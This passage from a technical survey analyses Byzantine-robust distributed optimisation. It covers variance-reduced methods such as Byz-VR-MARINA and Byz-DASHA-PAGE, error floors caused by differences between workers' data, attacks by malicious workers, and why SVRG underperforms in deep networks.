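E‖v_{k+1} − ∇f(x_{k+1})‖² ≤ (1 − p)‖v_k − ∇f(x_k)‖² + ((1 − p)L²/b)‖x_{k+1} − x_k‖². (1)

With probability p, the method computes a full gradient, which removes the old error. Otherwise, the old error remains and the method adds a new error proportional to the squared length of the step.

The second bounds the loss after the step x_{k+1} = x_k − γv_k. Smoothness gives

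f(x_{k+1}) ≤ f(x_k) − γ∇f(x_k)·v_k + (L/2)‖x_{k+1} − x_k‖².

Writing the inner product as half of ‖∇f(x_k)‖² + ‖v_k‖² − ‖v_k − ∇f(x_k)‖² turns this into

f(x_{k+1}) ≤ f(x_k) − (γ/2)‖∇f(x_k)‖² − (1/(2γ) − L/2)‖x_{k+1} − x_k‖² + (γ/2)‖v_k − ∇f(x_k)‖². (2)

For small γ, the third term on the right is a large negative multiple of the squared step length, and this can absorb the new error in (1). Adding γ/(2p) times (1) to (2) makes the old errors cancel. The terms in ‖x_{k+1} − x_k‖² then add up to something negative or zero if

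γ ≤ 1/(L(1 + √((1 − p)/(pb)))).

The remaining decrease is (γ/2)‖∇f(x_k)‖² per step, so after K steps the average squared gradient norm is at most 2(f(x_0) − f⋆)/(γK), where f⋆ is the minimum loss.

Setting p = b/(m + b) with b up to √m gives the count of order m + √m/ε² from the earlier comparison. Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for losses whose samples are smooth on average. The previous lower bound applied only when m was at most of order 1/ε⁴.

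Inequality (2) also holds for any vector v_k, biased or not. An error e adds (γ/2)‖e‖² whether it comes from random noise or from attackers, whereas SAGA's distance proof treats these two kinds of error differently.

### Byz-VR-MARINA step by step

Gorbunov and colleagues built their robust method, Byz-VR-MARINA, on this estimator. MARINA was an earlier distributed method with compressed messages, and VR stands for variance reduction. Without compression, each round goes as follows:

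1. The server flips a coin that lands heads with probability p, and sends the result and the current estimate v to all workers.
2. Every worker takes the step x_new = x − γv.
3. After heads, each honest worker computes its full gradient at x_new. After tails, it draws b samples and computes their average gradient change between x and x_new.
4. The server applies an agnostic robust aggregator, such as a median with bucketing. After heads, the result becomes the new v. After tails, the server adds it to the old v.

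When all honest workers hold the same data, their full gradients are identical and the aggregator returns their shared value exactly. After tails, the honest messages differ only because the workers drew different samples. Let Λ be a constant such that, between any two points, the change in a single sample's gradient differs from the change in the full gradient by at most Λ times the distance between the points, in root mean square. If every f_j is L-smooth, Λ is at most L, and in the running example Λ is 1 while L is 3. The honest spread ρ² is then at most (2Λ²/b)‖x_new − x‖², and the aggregator's squared error is at most cδ times this bound. Aggregation thus adds another multiple of the squared step length, which (2) can absorb if γ is small enough.

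For identical data, Gorbunov and colleagues prove that with γ = 1/(L + √A), where

A = (6(1 − p)Λ²/(pb)) × (4cδ/p + 1/(2(1 − δ)n)),

the squared gradient norm at a random iterate is at most 2(f(x_0) − f⋆)/(γ(K + 1)) in expectation. This bound goes to zero, so there is no error floor.

The method converges linearly if the loss also satisfies the gradient condition from earlier sections, ‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(x) − f⋆) for all x, known as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Li and colleagues give x² + 3 sin²x as an example of a non-convex function that meets it, with μ = 1/32. With γ the smaller of 1/(L + √(2A)) and p/(4μ),

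E[f(x_K)] − f⋆ ≤ (1 − γμ)^K (f(x_0) − f⋆).

With no attackers, δ is zero and these rates match PAGE's up to constants. Byrd-SAGA's theorem never recovers SAGA's rate in this way.

### Errors between full gradients

The two parts of A come from sampling noise and attacks, which accumulate differently. The server's estimate goes 1/p rounds on average without a full gradient. The honest workers' sampling errors partly cancel over those rounds, so their total variance grows in proportion to 1/p, and averaging over the honest workers divides it by their number. Attackers can push in the same direction every round, so a push of size e adds up to e/p, and its square is e²/p². Adding honest workers does not reduce this part.

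The earlier attack on SVRG, in which attackers decide the median of the two-sample example by always supporting the message from f₁, also works against the recursive estimator. If w is the point where the last full gradient was computed, the server's estimate is again x + w, and x moves towards −w. The small step that the theorem prescribes protects the method. This attack on the median corresponds to cδ = ½, and with p = 1/40 the theorem's step is about 1/139 instead of 1/8. After 40 rounds, x has moved from 1 to 0.50 instead of −0.99, and the next full gradient is computed at that point.

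Inequality (2) would give SVRG a similar guarantee. If the honest workers share a reference point w and refresh it with probability p, then

E‖x_{k+1} − w_{k+1}‖² ≤ (1 − p/2) E‖x_k − w_k‖² + (2/p) E‖x_{k+1} − x_k‖².

Combining this with the bound on SVRG's noise gives a step size with an attack term of order Λm√(cδ)/b^(3/2) for p = b/m, the same as in Byz-VR-MARINA. The recursive estimator improves only the term from honest noise, from order m/(b^(3/2)√n) to √m/(b√n). Much of the gain over the earlier SAGA and SVRG theorems therefore comes from the descent inequality rather than the estimator.

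### What p = b/m costs

Gorbunov and colleagues recommend p = b/m when messages are not compressed. A worker then computes 2b(1 − p) + pm sample gradients per round on average, which is less than 3b. The table gives the theorem's guarantee, with rounds expressed as a multiple of what full gradient descent needs, for m = 10,000 samples, b = 100, and 100 workers, ten of them malicious, with c = 1 and Λ = L.

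| p | Rounds | Gradients per worker and round | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 (= b/m) | 16.4 | 298 | 4,890 |
| 0.05 | 4.0 | 690 | 2,770 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 1,180 | 2,910 |
| 1 (full gradients only) | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Here p = b/m is too small, because p = 0.05 needs fewer rounds and fewer gradients. Without attackers, the setting in the first row would need only 1.2 times as many rounds as gradient descent, and b/m would be a good choice. Frequent full gradients help more under attack because they stop the errors that attackers introduce from adding up.

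The computation per round is also uneven, which the averages don't show. The server flips one coin for all workers, so they all compute their full gradients in the same rounds, and in this example such a round takes 50 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Larger batches also help more under attack. On a single machine, there is usually no reason to use more than √m samples per step. Gorbunov and colleagues find that with attackers, the number of rounds can keep falling until the batch size b reaches about (cδm²)^(1/3). In this example that is 215, compared with √m = 100.

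### Comparison with Byrd-SAGA, momentum and STORM

The next table uses the rates that Gorbunov and colleagues list for identical data, leaving out constants. The numbers are for 100 workers, ten of them malicious, with m = 1,000, b = 32 and σ = c = 1.

| Method | Rounds until ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worker momentum | 1/ε² + σ²(cδ + 1/n)/(bε⁴) | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁹ |
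| STORM | 1/ε² + σ√(cδ + 1/n)/(√b ε³) | 6.9 × 10⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁷ |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | (1 + √(cδm²/b³ + m/(b²n)))/ε² | 2.7 × 10⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁶ |
| Byrd-SAGA | no theorem for non-convex losses | | |

For strongly convex losses with κ = 100, Byrd-SAGA's rate gives about 1.2 × 10⁷ rounds and Byz-VR-MARINA's about 300, each times a logarithm.

Byz-VR-MARINA's advantage depends on the batch size and the target ε. With single-sample batches, it needs fewer rounds than STORM only when ε is below about 0.001. In the same setting, with the theorem's constants, it needs about 10% fewer gradients than full gradient descent but nine times as many rounds.

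The methods also rest on different assumptions. The momentum and STORM bounds require the sampling variance to be at most σ² everywhere. The running example violates this, because its variance, (3 − x)², is unbounded. Byz-VR-MARINA requires only that the samples' gradients change in similar ways as x changes. This assumption fails when independent noise is added to the gradients at the old and new iterates, because the noise does not cancel when one gradient is subtracted from the other.

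Byz-VR-MARINA keeps no memory of individual workers, so it is permutation-invariant. The error floor that Karimireddy and colleagues proved for permutation-invariant methods does not apply to it, because their theorem assumes noise that never shrinks, and the noise in Byz-VR-MARINA shrinks as the steps get smaller.

### The a9a experiment

The earlier logistic regression test with four honest workers and one malicious one, in which only Byz-VR-MARINA converged linearly, used the a9a dataset, a standard two-class problem. The workers used batches of 32, and the authors chose each method's step size from 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005. The five conditions were:

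- no attack;
- label flipping, in which the malicious worker trains on reversed labels;
- bit flipping, in which it reverses the sign of its update;
- the attack of Baruch and colleagues;
- the attack of Xie and colleagues, here −0.1 times the honest mean.

This experiment directly tests the theorem's prediction, since the data were identical and the loss was strongly convex. But it is a weak test of robustness, because a single attacker cannot collude, and buckets of two turn the five messages into three, of which at most one is corrupt. The last attack would do little harm even to a plain average, which would still point in the right direction at 78% of its proper length.

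Results were more mixed in a larger test, which divided the shuffled a9a dataset among 15 honest workers and added five malicious ones. Byz-VR-MARINA did best without an attack and against the Baruch and Xie attacks, while momentum did best against label and bit flipping. Results on a second dataset, w8a, were similar. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest automatic choice of defence as a topic for future work.

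The Byz-VR-MARINA paper omits Byrd-SAGA from its experiments because the gradient table grows with the dataset and does not suit batched gradient computation in PyTorch, the software used. That reason is debatable for logistic regression, where the table can hold one number per sample. The paper instead reports tests of Byrd-SVRG, which uses SVRG corrections in place of SAGA's, on logistic regression with a non-convex regulariser. Byz-VR-MARINA converged to the exact solution both without an attack and under the Baruch attack, while Byrd-SVRG stopped some distance away. Since Fedin and Gorbunov's robust SVRG did about as well as Byz-VR-MARINA, the recursive estimator may not have caused the difference.

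### Sampling a few workers per round

Byz-VR-MARINA requires every worker to participate in every round, which is unrealistic when the workers are phones. If the server samples only a few workers per round, malicious workers will occasionally be the majority of the sample. When ten of 100 workers are malicious and the server samples five, this happens in about one round in 150, and a single such round can ruin the model.

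Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, solve this by clipping. In rounds without full gradients, the server shortens every received gradient change to length at most

α‖x_new − x‖,

where α is a constant. Smoothness guarantees that an honest gradient change is no longer than L‖x_new − x‖, so with α = L the server never alters an honest, uncompressed message. A malicious message can do damage only in proportion to the last step, even if every sampled worker is malicious. This is the quantity that (2) can absorb. SAGA or SVRG directions offer no such natural limit, because their length does not shrink with the latest step.

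Full gradients have no such limit either, so the server samples a larger group in those rounds. In the example, it would need at least 21 workers to guarantee an honest majority. An earlier method for partial participation required every round to have three times as many participants as there were malicious workers.

Malinovsky and colleagues prove convergence bounds that reduce to those of Byz-VR-MARINA when all workers participate. They also prove that sampling fewer workers is sometimes better in theory. Their experiments include a heuristic that applies clipping to other Byzantine-robust methods. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* adds an analysis without full-batch gradients.

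### Byz-DASHA-PAGE

In Byz-VR-MARINA, the attackers' influence lasts until the next full gradient because every worker adds its gradient change to the server's estimate, which already contains the attackers' earlier distortions. In Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0, a variant by Rammal and colleagues, each worker instead adds the change to its own previous estimate v_i, and the server aggregates the v_i afresh in every round.

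Honest workers' estimates still drift apart between full gradients because each worker accumulates its own sampling errors. But the aggregator's error is now a fraction of that spread in the current round, instead of the sum of biases from every round since the last full gradient, so the 1/p² in the attack term becomes 1/p. With single samples, m = 1,000, 90 honest workers and cδ = 0.1, the factor in front of 1/ε² falls from about 317 to 14.

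Their other method, Byz-DASHA-PAGE, also handles compression better. Following the description in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025), each honest worker keeps two vectors, its PAGE estimate h_i and a vector g_i that the server can reconstruct from the worker's messages. In each round:

1. The worker updates h_i, either with a full gradient or by adding a gradient change.
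2. It compresses and sends the change in h_i plus a fraction of the previous gap h_i − g_i, so that g_i catches up with h_i.
3. Both sides add the compressed message to g_i, and the server aggregates all the g_i.

Byz-VR-MARINA already tolerates much stronger compression than BROADCAST. Gorbunov and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 samples per worker, sending 0.1% of the coordinates makes an ordinary round about 1,000 times cheaper and increases the number of rounds only about 30 times. But its full-gradient rounds need uncompressed messages, and Byz-DASHA-PAGE removes this requirement. The server has to store one vector per worker in exchange. With unbiased compression of strength ω, Byz-DASHA-PAGE needs on the order of

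(1 + (ω + √m/b)(1/√((1 − δ)n) + √(cδ)))/ε²

rounds. Compression and sampling now contribute separate terms instead of multiplying each other. The method also has a lower error floor than Byz-VR-MARINA when workers' data differ.

### Double momentum without full gradients

All these methods still compute a full gradient now and then. Byz-VR-DM21, the variance-reduced method in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum*, published in March 2026, does not. Each honest worker computes a STORM estimate v_i and then averages it a second time:

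u_i ← (1 − η)u_i + ηv_i,

where η is the weight on the newest value. It compresses the difference u_i − g_i, sends the result, and adds it to g_i. The server does the same and aggregates the g_i. The compressor can be biased, for instance one that keeps only the largest coordinates, because whatever it drops stays in the difference and the worker can send it later.

For ordinary momentum without STORM's correction, the second averaging halves the variance when η is small. The corresponding method, Byz-DM21, needs of order 1/ε⁴ rounds, and Byz-VR-DM21 needs of order

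σ√(R + 1)/(√((1 − δ)n) ε³) + σ(R + 1)/ε³,

where R is again the aggregator's error as a multiple of the honest spread. Neither needs large batches, and both work on streaming data.

The last term does not shrink as honest workers join, even if R is zero, whereas STORM's bound without compression improves with more workers. Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, Byz-VR-DM21's count grows like 1/ε instead of log(1/ε), so the method loses linear convergence by giving up full gradients.

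Whether this trade is good depends on the dataset size, because the rate of Byz-VR-DM21 does not contain m. With a million samples per worker, single-sample batches, no compression, 90 honest workers, σ = 1 and R = 0.84 (the trimmed mean's value at 10% malicious workers), Byz-VR-DM21 needs fewer rounds than Byz-DASHA-PAGE when ε is above about 0.002. With 1,000 samples per worker, ε must be above about 0.06. In the paper's experiments, Byz-VR-DM21 converged faster than the methods it was compared with and reached a smaller final error.

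## Differences between workers' data, which noise reduction leaves in place

Even if every worker computes its full gradient, so that σ² = 0, workers with different data still send different messages. If eight of ten workers have the loss ½x² and the other two have ½x² − 5x, the server receives eight messages of x and two of x − 5. SAGA and SVRG bring each honest message closer to that worker's full gradient, so the difference of 5 between the two groups remains.

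### The same messages with two different minima

The two workers who send x − 5 may be honest people with unusual data, or attackers who only pretend to have such data.

| | All ten are honest | Workers 9 and 10 are malicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages | eight of x, two of x − 5 | eight of x, two of x − 5 |
| Average honest loss | ½x² − x | ½x² |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 |
| ζ² | 4 | 0 |

The server gets the same messages in both cases, so it must give the same answer. Plain averaging leads to 1 and the median leads to 0, and each is wrong in one case. Stopping at 0.5 halves the worst error but is wrong in both cases.

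Karimireddy and colleagues turn this example into a lower bound that holds for every algorithm. A fraction δ of the workers gets an extra slope of ζ/√δ, which keeps the heterogeneity within ζ² and puts the two minima ζ√δ/μ apart. In at least one of the two cases, the algorithm's output has a squared gradient norm of at least δζ²/4 and a loss at least δζ²/(8μ) above the minimum. With the example's numbers, the construction has ζ² = 5, and these bounds are 0.25 and 0.125.

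A server that tracked senders could avoid the earlier lower bound for sampling noise by detecting that the same workers always sent the unusual messages. Tracking does not help here, because an honest worker with unusual data also sends unusual messages every time. Nor do more rounds, momentum or better gradient estimates. Even with all ten loss functions known exactly, the server could not determine which ones to count. It needs information from outside the messages, such as its own clean dataset, which Ruan and colleagues note is often unavailable.

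### Copying an honest worker

Attackers can also exploit real differences between honest workers. The copying attack described earlier does this by giving one honest worker's data too much weight. To choose which worker to copy, Karimireddy and colleagues have the attackers watch the honest messages for a while, estimate the direction in which the messages vary most, and pick a worker who is far out in that direction. No filter can remove the copies without the risk of removing the original too.

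Unlike sampling noise, differences between workers' data persist from round to round. In the earlier example, workers sent +1 or −1 at random, so the median's error changed direction between rounds. If each worker instead sends its own fixed value, the median is wrong in the same direction every time.

Larger batches do not fix the problem of workers having different data, because they only give each worker a more precise gradient for its own digits. On the unbalanced MNIST task without attackers, the medians and Krum reached about 98% accuracy when workers had similar data, well above their earlier scores when workers had different digits.

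### Error floors in the guarantees

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that worker momentum reaches an average squared gradient norm of order cδζ², which matches their lower bound up to the aggregator's constant c. The published error floors for variance-reduced methods are much higher. The table uses δ = 0.1 and c = 1.

| Result | Error measure | Floor | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower bound | squared gradient | δζ²/4 | 0.025ζ² |
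| Worker momentum | squared gradient | order cδζ² | 0.1ζ² times a constant |
| Byz-VR-MARINA, p = 1 | squared gradient | 24cδζ²/p | 2.4ζ² |
| Byz-VR-MARINA, p = 0.01 | squared gradient | 24cδζ²/p | 240ζ² |
| Lower bound | squared distance | δζ²/(4μ²) | 0.025ζ²/μ² |
| Byrd-SAGA | squared distance | 10C²ζ²/μ² | 51ζ²/μ² |

Byrd-SAGA's floor stays at 40ζ²/μ² even without attackers, because C is still 2. For Byz-VR-MARINA, the theorem of Gorbunov and colleagues suggests that computing full gradients less often raises the floor. With p = 0.01, the bound guarantees only that the gradient norm falls to about 15ζ.

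The factor 1/p appears to come from the proof rather than the method. In the example with ten workers, every worker's gradient changes by the same amount between two points, so the honest messages agree in the rounds between full gradients and the aggregator adds no error. The estimate keeps the error from the last full-gradient round until the next one replaces it with an error of the same size. The final error therefore does not depend on the time between full-gradient rounds.

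The same reasoning works in general if the proof treats the two kinds of round separately. Let e_k be the error of the server's estimate.

- In a full-gradient round, the old error disappears and the new squared error is at most about 2cδζ².
- In any other round, the workers send gradient changes. Their spread is proportional to the length of the last step and does not contain ζ².

Combining the two gives

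E‖e_{k+1}‖² ≤ (1 − p/2) E‖e_k‖² + A′ E‖x_{k+1} − x_k‖² + 2pcδζ²,

where A′ collects the smoothness constants. The ζ² term enters with weight p, which cancels the 1/p that the proof later puts in front of this inequality. The descent inequality from the section on recursive estimators absorbs the step-length term if γ is small enough. What remains is a floor of about 4cδζ², or 0.4ζ² in the table's setting, for any p.

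Gorbunov and colleagues state their theorem for the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition without the factor 1/p, but they include the factor in their text and comparison table. The two methods of Rammal and colleagues remove the factor by changing the algorithm, and both have floors of order cδζ². The argument above suggests that this change is not needed to remove the factor.

In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) give further evidence that noise reduction need not raise the floor, the part of the error that attackers can maintain forever. They prove lower bounds on this floor and on the optimisation error ε, which shrinks with more gradients. For non-convex losses, their variance-reduced method matches both bounds up to logarithmic factors. For strongly convex losses, their floor on the gradient norm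 is still √κ times the lower bound, a factor of 10 when the condition number κ is 100.

### When removing noise is worthwhile

The floor of robust SGD is proportional to σ² + ζ², so even perfect noise reduction, which leaves ζ², lowers the floor only by a factor of 1 + σ²/ζ². This factor is two when σ² and ζ² are equal. If σ² is 100 times ζ², a batch of 100 samples already brings the floor to within a factor of two of the best possible value, so SAGA or SVRG can gain little more.

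The gain is largest when ζ² is close to zero, which happens in two common settings:

- **Shared data.** All workers can draw from the same dataset, so ζ² = 0. Gorbunov and colleagues consider this realistic for collaborative training, where volunteers can stream the data in chunks as they need them.
- **Randomly dealt data.** An operator shuffles the samples and gives each worker m of them. A worker's full gradient is then an average over m random samples, so ζ² is about σ²/m. With 1,000 samples per worker, removing the noise can lower the floor about 1,000 times.

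With dealt data, the remaining floor is larger than the statistical error from the limited dataset. For a quadratic loss, attackers can cause a squared distance of about cδσ²/(mμ²), while the statistical error with n workers is about σ²/(nmμ²). The ratio is cδn, or c times the number of attackers. With c = 1, ten attackers among 100 workers can do about as much harm as losing nine tenths of the data.

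In federated learning, ζ² may be as large as σ² or larger.

### Averaging messages before SAGA's geometric median

The server can reduce the effect of heterogeneity by mixing messages before it aggregates them, as in bucketing. *Byzantine-Robust Variance-Reduced Federated Learning over Distributed Non-i.i.d. Data* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) combines SAGA, which removes the sampling noise, with resampling, a step similar to bucketing that shrinks the differences between workers. The server forms n averages of s randomly chosen messages each, using no message more than s times in total, and takes the geometric median of the averages.

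For strongly convex losses, their floor on the squared distance to the minimum is 5dC_s²ζ²/μ², with

d = (n − 1)/(sn − 1) and C_s = (2 − 2sδ)/(1 − 2sδ).

The factor d is close to 1/s and reflects the benefit of averaging. C_s replaces C because one attacker can corrupt s averages, and the theorem requires δ to be below 1/(2s). Setting s = 1 gives Byrd-SAGA, with half the floor that Wu and colleagues proved. The table gives dC_s² for 30 workers.

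| Attackers | Byrd-SAGA (s = 1) | Resampling with s = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 7.1 | 17.7 |

According to the bounds, resampling helps with up to four attackers and hurts with more. It did better in experiments than the bounds suggest. Peng and colleagues trained a linear classifier on MNIST with 30 workers, where each group of three held a single digit. Six attackers copied an honest worker, so no worker contributed real data for two digits and the best possible accuracy was 80%. The combined method reached about 73%. Byrd-SAGA, Krum and the geometric median with plain SGD did worse. Resampling with plain SGD was more robust than these three but less accurate than the combined method.

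The method also did well with s = 3 and s = 4, beyond what the theorem allows, but that result depends on the attack. With s = 4, six attackers typically corrupt nearly 60% of the averages, so they could control the geometric median by sending very large vectors instead of copies.

In a test with a small neural network on the COVTYPE dataset and three attackers among 21 workers, the combination clearly beat both Byrd-SAGA and resampled SGD. This suggests that both sources of disagreement mattered.

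Random mixing sometimes fails to reduce heterogeneity. If four workers send 1, 1, −1 and −1, random pairing puts equal messages together one time in three, and the averages are then as far apart as the original messages. Allouah and colleagues prove that bucketing cannot guarantee a reduction in heterogeneity in the worst case, whatever the bucket size, and point out that attackers can do the most damage in the rounds where it fails. In their experiments, nearest-neighbour averaging consistently estimated the honest mean better than bucketing did.

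### Differences that grow with the gradient

A constant bound ζ² on heterogeneity is often unrealistic. If two workers each hold one of the losses from the running example, ½x² + 3x and (3/2)x² − 3x, the distance of their gradients from the mean grows without limit as |x| grows. Ruan and colleagues note that the constant bound already fails for simple least-squares regression. Their weaker condition replaces ζ² with ζ² + B²‖∇f(x)‖². The two losses satisfy it with B² = ½ and ζ² = 18, or with B² = 1 and ζ² = 12, so the same problem has many valid pairs of constants, and a larger B² can allow a smaller ζ².

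If ζ² is zero, all honest workers' gradients are zero at the same point, and the lower bound of order δζ² is also zero. Very large models can come close to this because they can fit every worker's data at once. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that when ζ² is zero and B² is below 1/(60cδ), worker momentum with an agnostic aggregator drives the gradient to zero. For δ = 0.1 and c = 1, this limit on B² is 1/6.

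A large B² is dangerous even when ζ² is zero. Suppose one of four workers is malicious. Two workers have a constant loss and always send 0, one sends x − D, and one sends x + D. The honest minimum is D if the worker sending x + D is malicious, and −D if the worker sending x − D is malicious. In both cases ζ² = 0 and B² = 2, and the server receives the same gradients, so it cannot tell which case it is in. D can be arbitrarily large, so the possible error has no limit.

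Gaucher and colleagues quote a general theorem that no algorithm can give a useful guarantee once δ exceeds 1/(2 + B²). For B² = 2 this is one quarter, the share of attackers in the example, and for B² = 8 it is 10%. Below that threshold, the loss can still end at least

δζ²/(8μ(1 − (2 + B²)δ))

above its minimum.

The same constant limits variance-reduced methods. In the comparison by Rammal and colleagues, Byz-VR-MARINA provably tolerates a share of malicious workers up to p/(cB²), while their two methods tolerate up to 1/((c + √c)B²). With c = B² = 1 and p = 0.01, these limits are 1% and 50%.

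### Robust aggregation as an inexact gradient

Once the workers send full gradients, the server's only remaining error is the aggregator's. In the paper published in February 2026, Gaucher and colleagues treat the aggregator's output g as an inexact gradient and use existing theory for such gradients. Let R be the aggregator's squared error as a multiple of the honest spread, as before. Then

‖g − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ Rζ² + RB²‖∇f(x)‖².

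Putting this into the descent inequality from the previous section, with γ at most 1/L, gives

f(x_{k+1}) ≤ f(x_k) − (γ/2)(1 − RB²)‖∇f(x_k)‖² + (γ/2)Rζ².

If f is μ-strongly convex and RB² is below 1, the loss gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − γμ(1 − RB²) per round, down to a floor of

Rζ²/(2μ(1 − RB²)).

With the clipping rule, R is 2δ/(1 − 3δ). For δ = 0.1 and B = 0, the floor is 0.14ζ²/μ, about nine times the lower bound of 0.016ζ²/μ. Ordinary gradient descent thus reaches the best possible floor up to a constant, without tracking which worker sent which message. Better algorithms can still reduce the number of rounds, which is about κ log(1/ε) for gradient descent.

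### Fewer rounds when workers' losses are similar

Suppose that the server has a substitute loss f̂, from a small dataset of its own or from a worker it trusts. In each round of PIGS, the method that Gaucher and colleagues propose, the server computes the robust gradient g at x_k and then chooses x_{k+1} to minimise approximately

f̂(x) + (g − ∇f̂(x_k))·x + ‖x − x_k‖²/(2η),

where η is a step size. The second term corrects the slope of f̂ at the current point, so the substitute only needs to have roughly the right curvature. This is the same idea as SVRG's correction, applied to a whole loss function. If f̂ differs from f only by a linear term, and the server uses a very large η, one round with an exact g reaches the minimum.

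Let Δ bound how fast the gradient of f − f̂ can change. PIGS then needs on the order of (Δ/μ) log(1/ε) rounds instead of (L/μ) log(1/ε). When data is dealt to workers at random, Δ is roughly L/√m, ignoring logarithmic factors. For m = 10,000 and κ = L/μ = 10,000, Δ/μ is about 100, so the number of rounds falls by a factor of about 100.

However, the guarantee covers few attackers. For convex losses whose curvature differs by at most Δ between workers, the theorem requires 2RΔ²/μ² to be below ¼. With Δ/μ = 100 and the clipping rule, this allows about one attacker in 160,000 workers. If 10% of workers are malicious, Δ has to be below 0.66μ. The condition covers the worst case, and the method may tolerate more attackers in practice.

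Acceleration involves a similar trade-off. The accelerated method in the same paper needs about √κ log(1/ε) rounds and keeps the floor at order Rζ²/μ, but it requires RB² to be below about 1/√κ, while gradient descent only requires it to be below 1. For κ = 10,000, the limit falls to about 0.01. Earlier analyses required RB² to be below 1/κ or an even stricter limit. The accelerated method of Shi and colleagues covers only B = 0. Gaucher and colleagues report an error in its original analysis, which Shi and colleagues have since corrected in unpublished work.

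In experiments with logistic regression on MNIST, gradient descent was much slower than the new methods. In one test, 40 honest workers had mildly different data and one attacker used the attack of Baruch and colleagues. The training loss levelled off above its minimum, as the theory predicts, and the level rose with more attackers or greater differences between workers' data. PIGS was about as robust as gradient descent. Of the two similarity-based methods, PIGS was faster when workers had similar data. The accelerated version was faster when their data were very different, but it tolerated significantly fewer attackers.

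## Variance reduction in deep neural networks

SVRG and SAGA reduce noise only while a sample's old gradient still resembles its new one. Most of the robust methods described so far were tested on logistic regression or small networks, where the two gradients usually stay similar. In larger networks they can stop being similar within a fraction of an epoch (one pass over the training data), and SVRG then makes an honest worker's messages noisier than plain SGD would.

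### The variance ratio

In *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning*, Defazio and Bottou (2018) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with SVRG, taking a new reference point once per epoch. Several times per epoch, they estimated the variance of the SVRG direction with a pass over the full dataset and divided it by the variance of the ordinary stochastic gradient.

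SVRG reduces noise when the ratio of its gradient variance to that of SGD is below 1. If the old and new gradients have equal variance but are uncorrelated, the ratio is 2, because their variances add. SVRG needs a ratio below 1/3 to be worth its computation, because it computes about three gradients per step. With the same computation, SGD could use a batch three times as large, which would cut its variance to a third.

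The table describes the period before epoch 150, when they first cut the step size of 0.1 by a factor of ten.

| Network | Parameters | Variance ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | 62,000 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| ResNet-18, scaled down | 69,000 | below 1 for part of the epoch, early in training |
| ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | above 1 for most of each epoch |
| DenseNet | 1.5 million | above 1 for most of each epoch |

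In the two larger networks, SVRG reduced the gradient variance by only half 2% of the way through an epoch. By 11%, its variance exceeded SGD's, and with an older reference point it was about twice SGD's. More frequent full passes could not fix this, because refreshing the reference point every 11% of an epoch would require about ten times as much computation and still leave some steps as noisy as SGD's.

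This undermines the robustness argument. If workers have similar data, the error bound of a robust aggregator is proportional to the variance of the sampling noise, so a variance ratio of 2 doubles the bound. Attackers could therefore cause more error if workers trained the DenseNet with SVRG than with SGD.

### Fast iterates and losses that change

SVRG's noise is bounded by L²‖x − w‖², so it could be greater in larger networks because the gradient changes faster or because the iterate moves further from the reference point. Defazio and Bottou measured both at epoch 50. They estimated the curvature as the change in a mini-batch gradient since the reference point, divided by the distance moved. The curvature was very similar for LeNet and the DenseNet, but the DenseNet's iterate moved away from the reference point much faster. The reference point therefore goes stale in every epoch, as it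 did in the earlier two-function example.

Three standard training techniques cause further trouble, because they make a sample's loss change from one evaluation to the next:

- **Data augmentation** applies a random crop or flip to each image. Suppose the choice of sample contributes a variance of 3 to the gradient and the choice of transform contributes 2, so SGD has a variance of 5. If the old gradient used a different transform from the new one, subtracting it cancels the 3 but doubles the 2. SVRG's variance is then 4 even at the reference point, where it should be zero.
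- **Batch normalisation** rescales the values inside the network by their mean and variance over the current batch, so a sample's loss depends on the other samples in its batch. Software libraries also keep running averages of these statistics for use after training. SVRG evaluates the network at two points per step, which mixes the statistics of both and made training diverge.
- **Dropout** sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero, usually half. The old and new gradients of a sample then come from different random patterns.

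The remedies are to reuse each sample's transform and dropout pattern, and to restore the batch statistics after each evaluation at the reference point. Defazio and Bottou reused the transforms, restored the batch statistics and used no dropout when measuring the ratios in the table, so the table shows SVRG under favourable conditions.

Training speed followed the same pattern as the variance. SVRG trained LeNet slightly faster than SGD, but it was a little slower on the DenseNet and on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs. Switching to SVRG after 20, 40, 60 or 80 epochs of SGD did not improve a ResNet-50 on ImageNet either. SARAH-style methods did not converge reliably, which Defazio and Bottou attribute to errors that build up between full gradients. Byz-VR-MARINA uses the same kind of recursive estimator, so its results on logistic regression may not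 carry over to deep networks. Defazio and Bottou also warn that MNIST is a poor guide to harder problems, and much of the evidence for Byzantine-robust training comes from MNIST.

### A weaker correction

Yin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Coefficient Makes SVRG Effective*, keep SVRG's correction but multiply it by a coefficient α. With X the fresh gradient and Y the old gradient of the same samples, the direction is

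X − α(Y − E[Y]).

This is unbiased for every α, unlike the weighted estimate in the SAGA paper, where α also multiplies X. Its variance is

Var(X) − 2αCov(X, Y) + α²Var(Y).

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α* = Cov(X, Y)/Var(Y) = r σ_X/σ_Y,

where r is the correlation between X and Y, and σ_X and σ_Y are their standard deviations. Substituting α* back gives a variance of (1 − r²)Var(X), which never exceeds SGD's.

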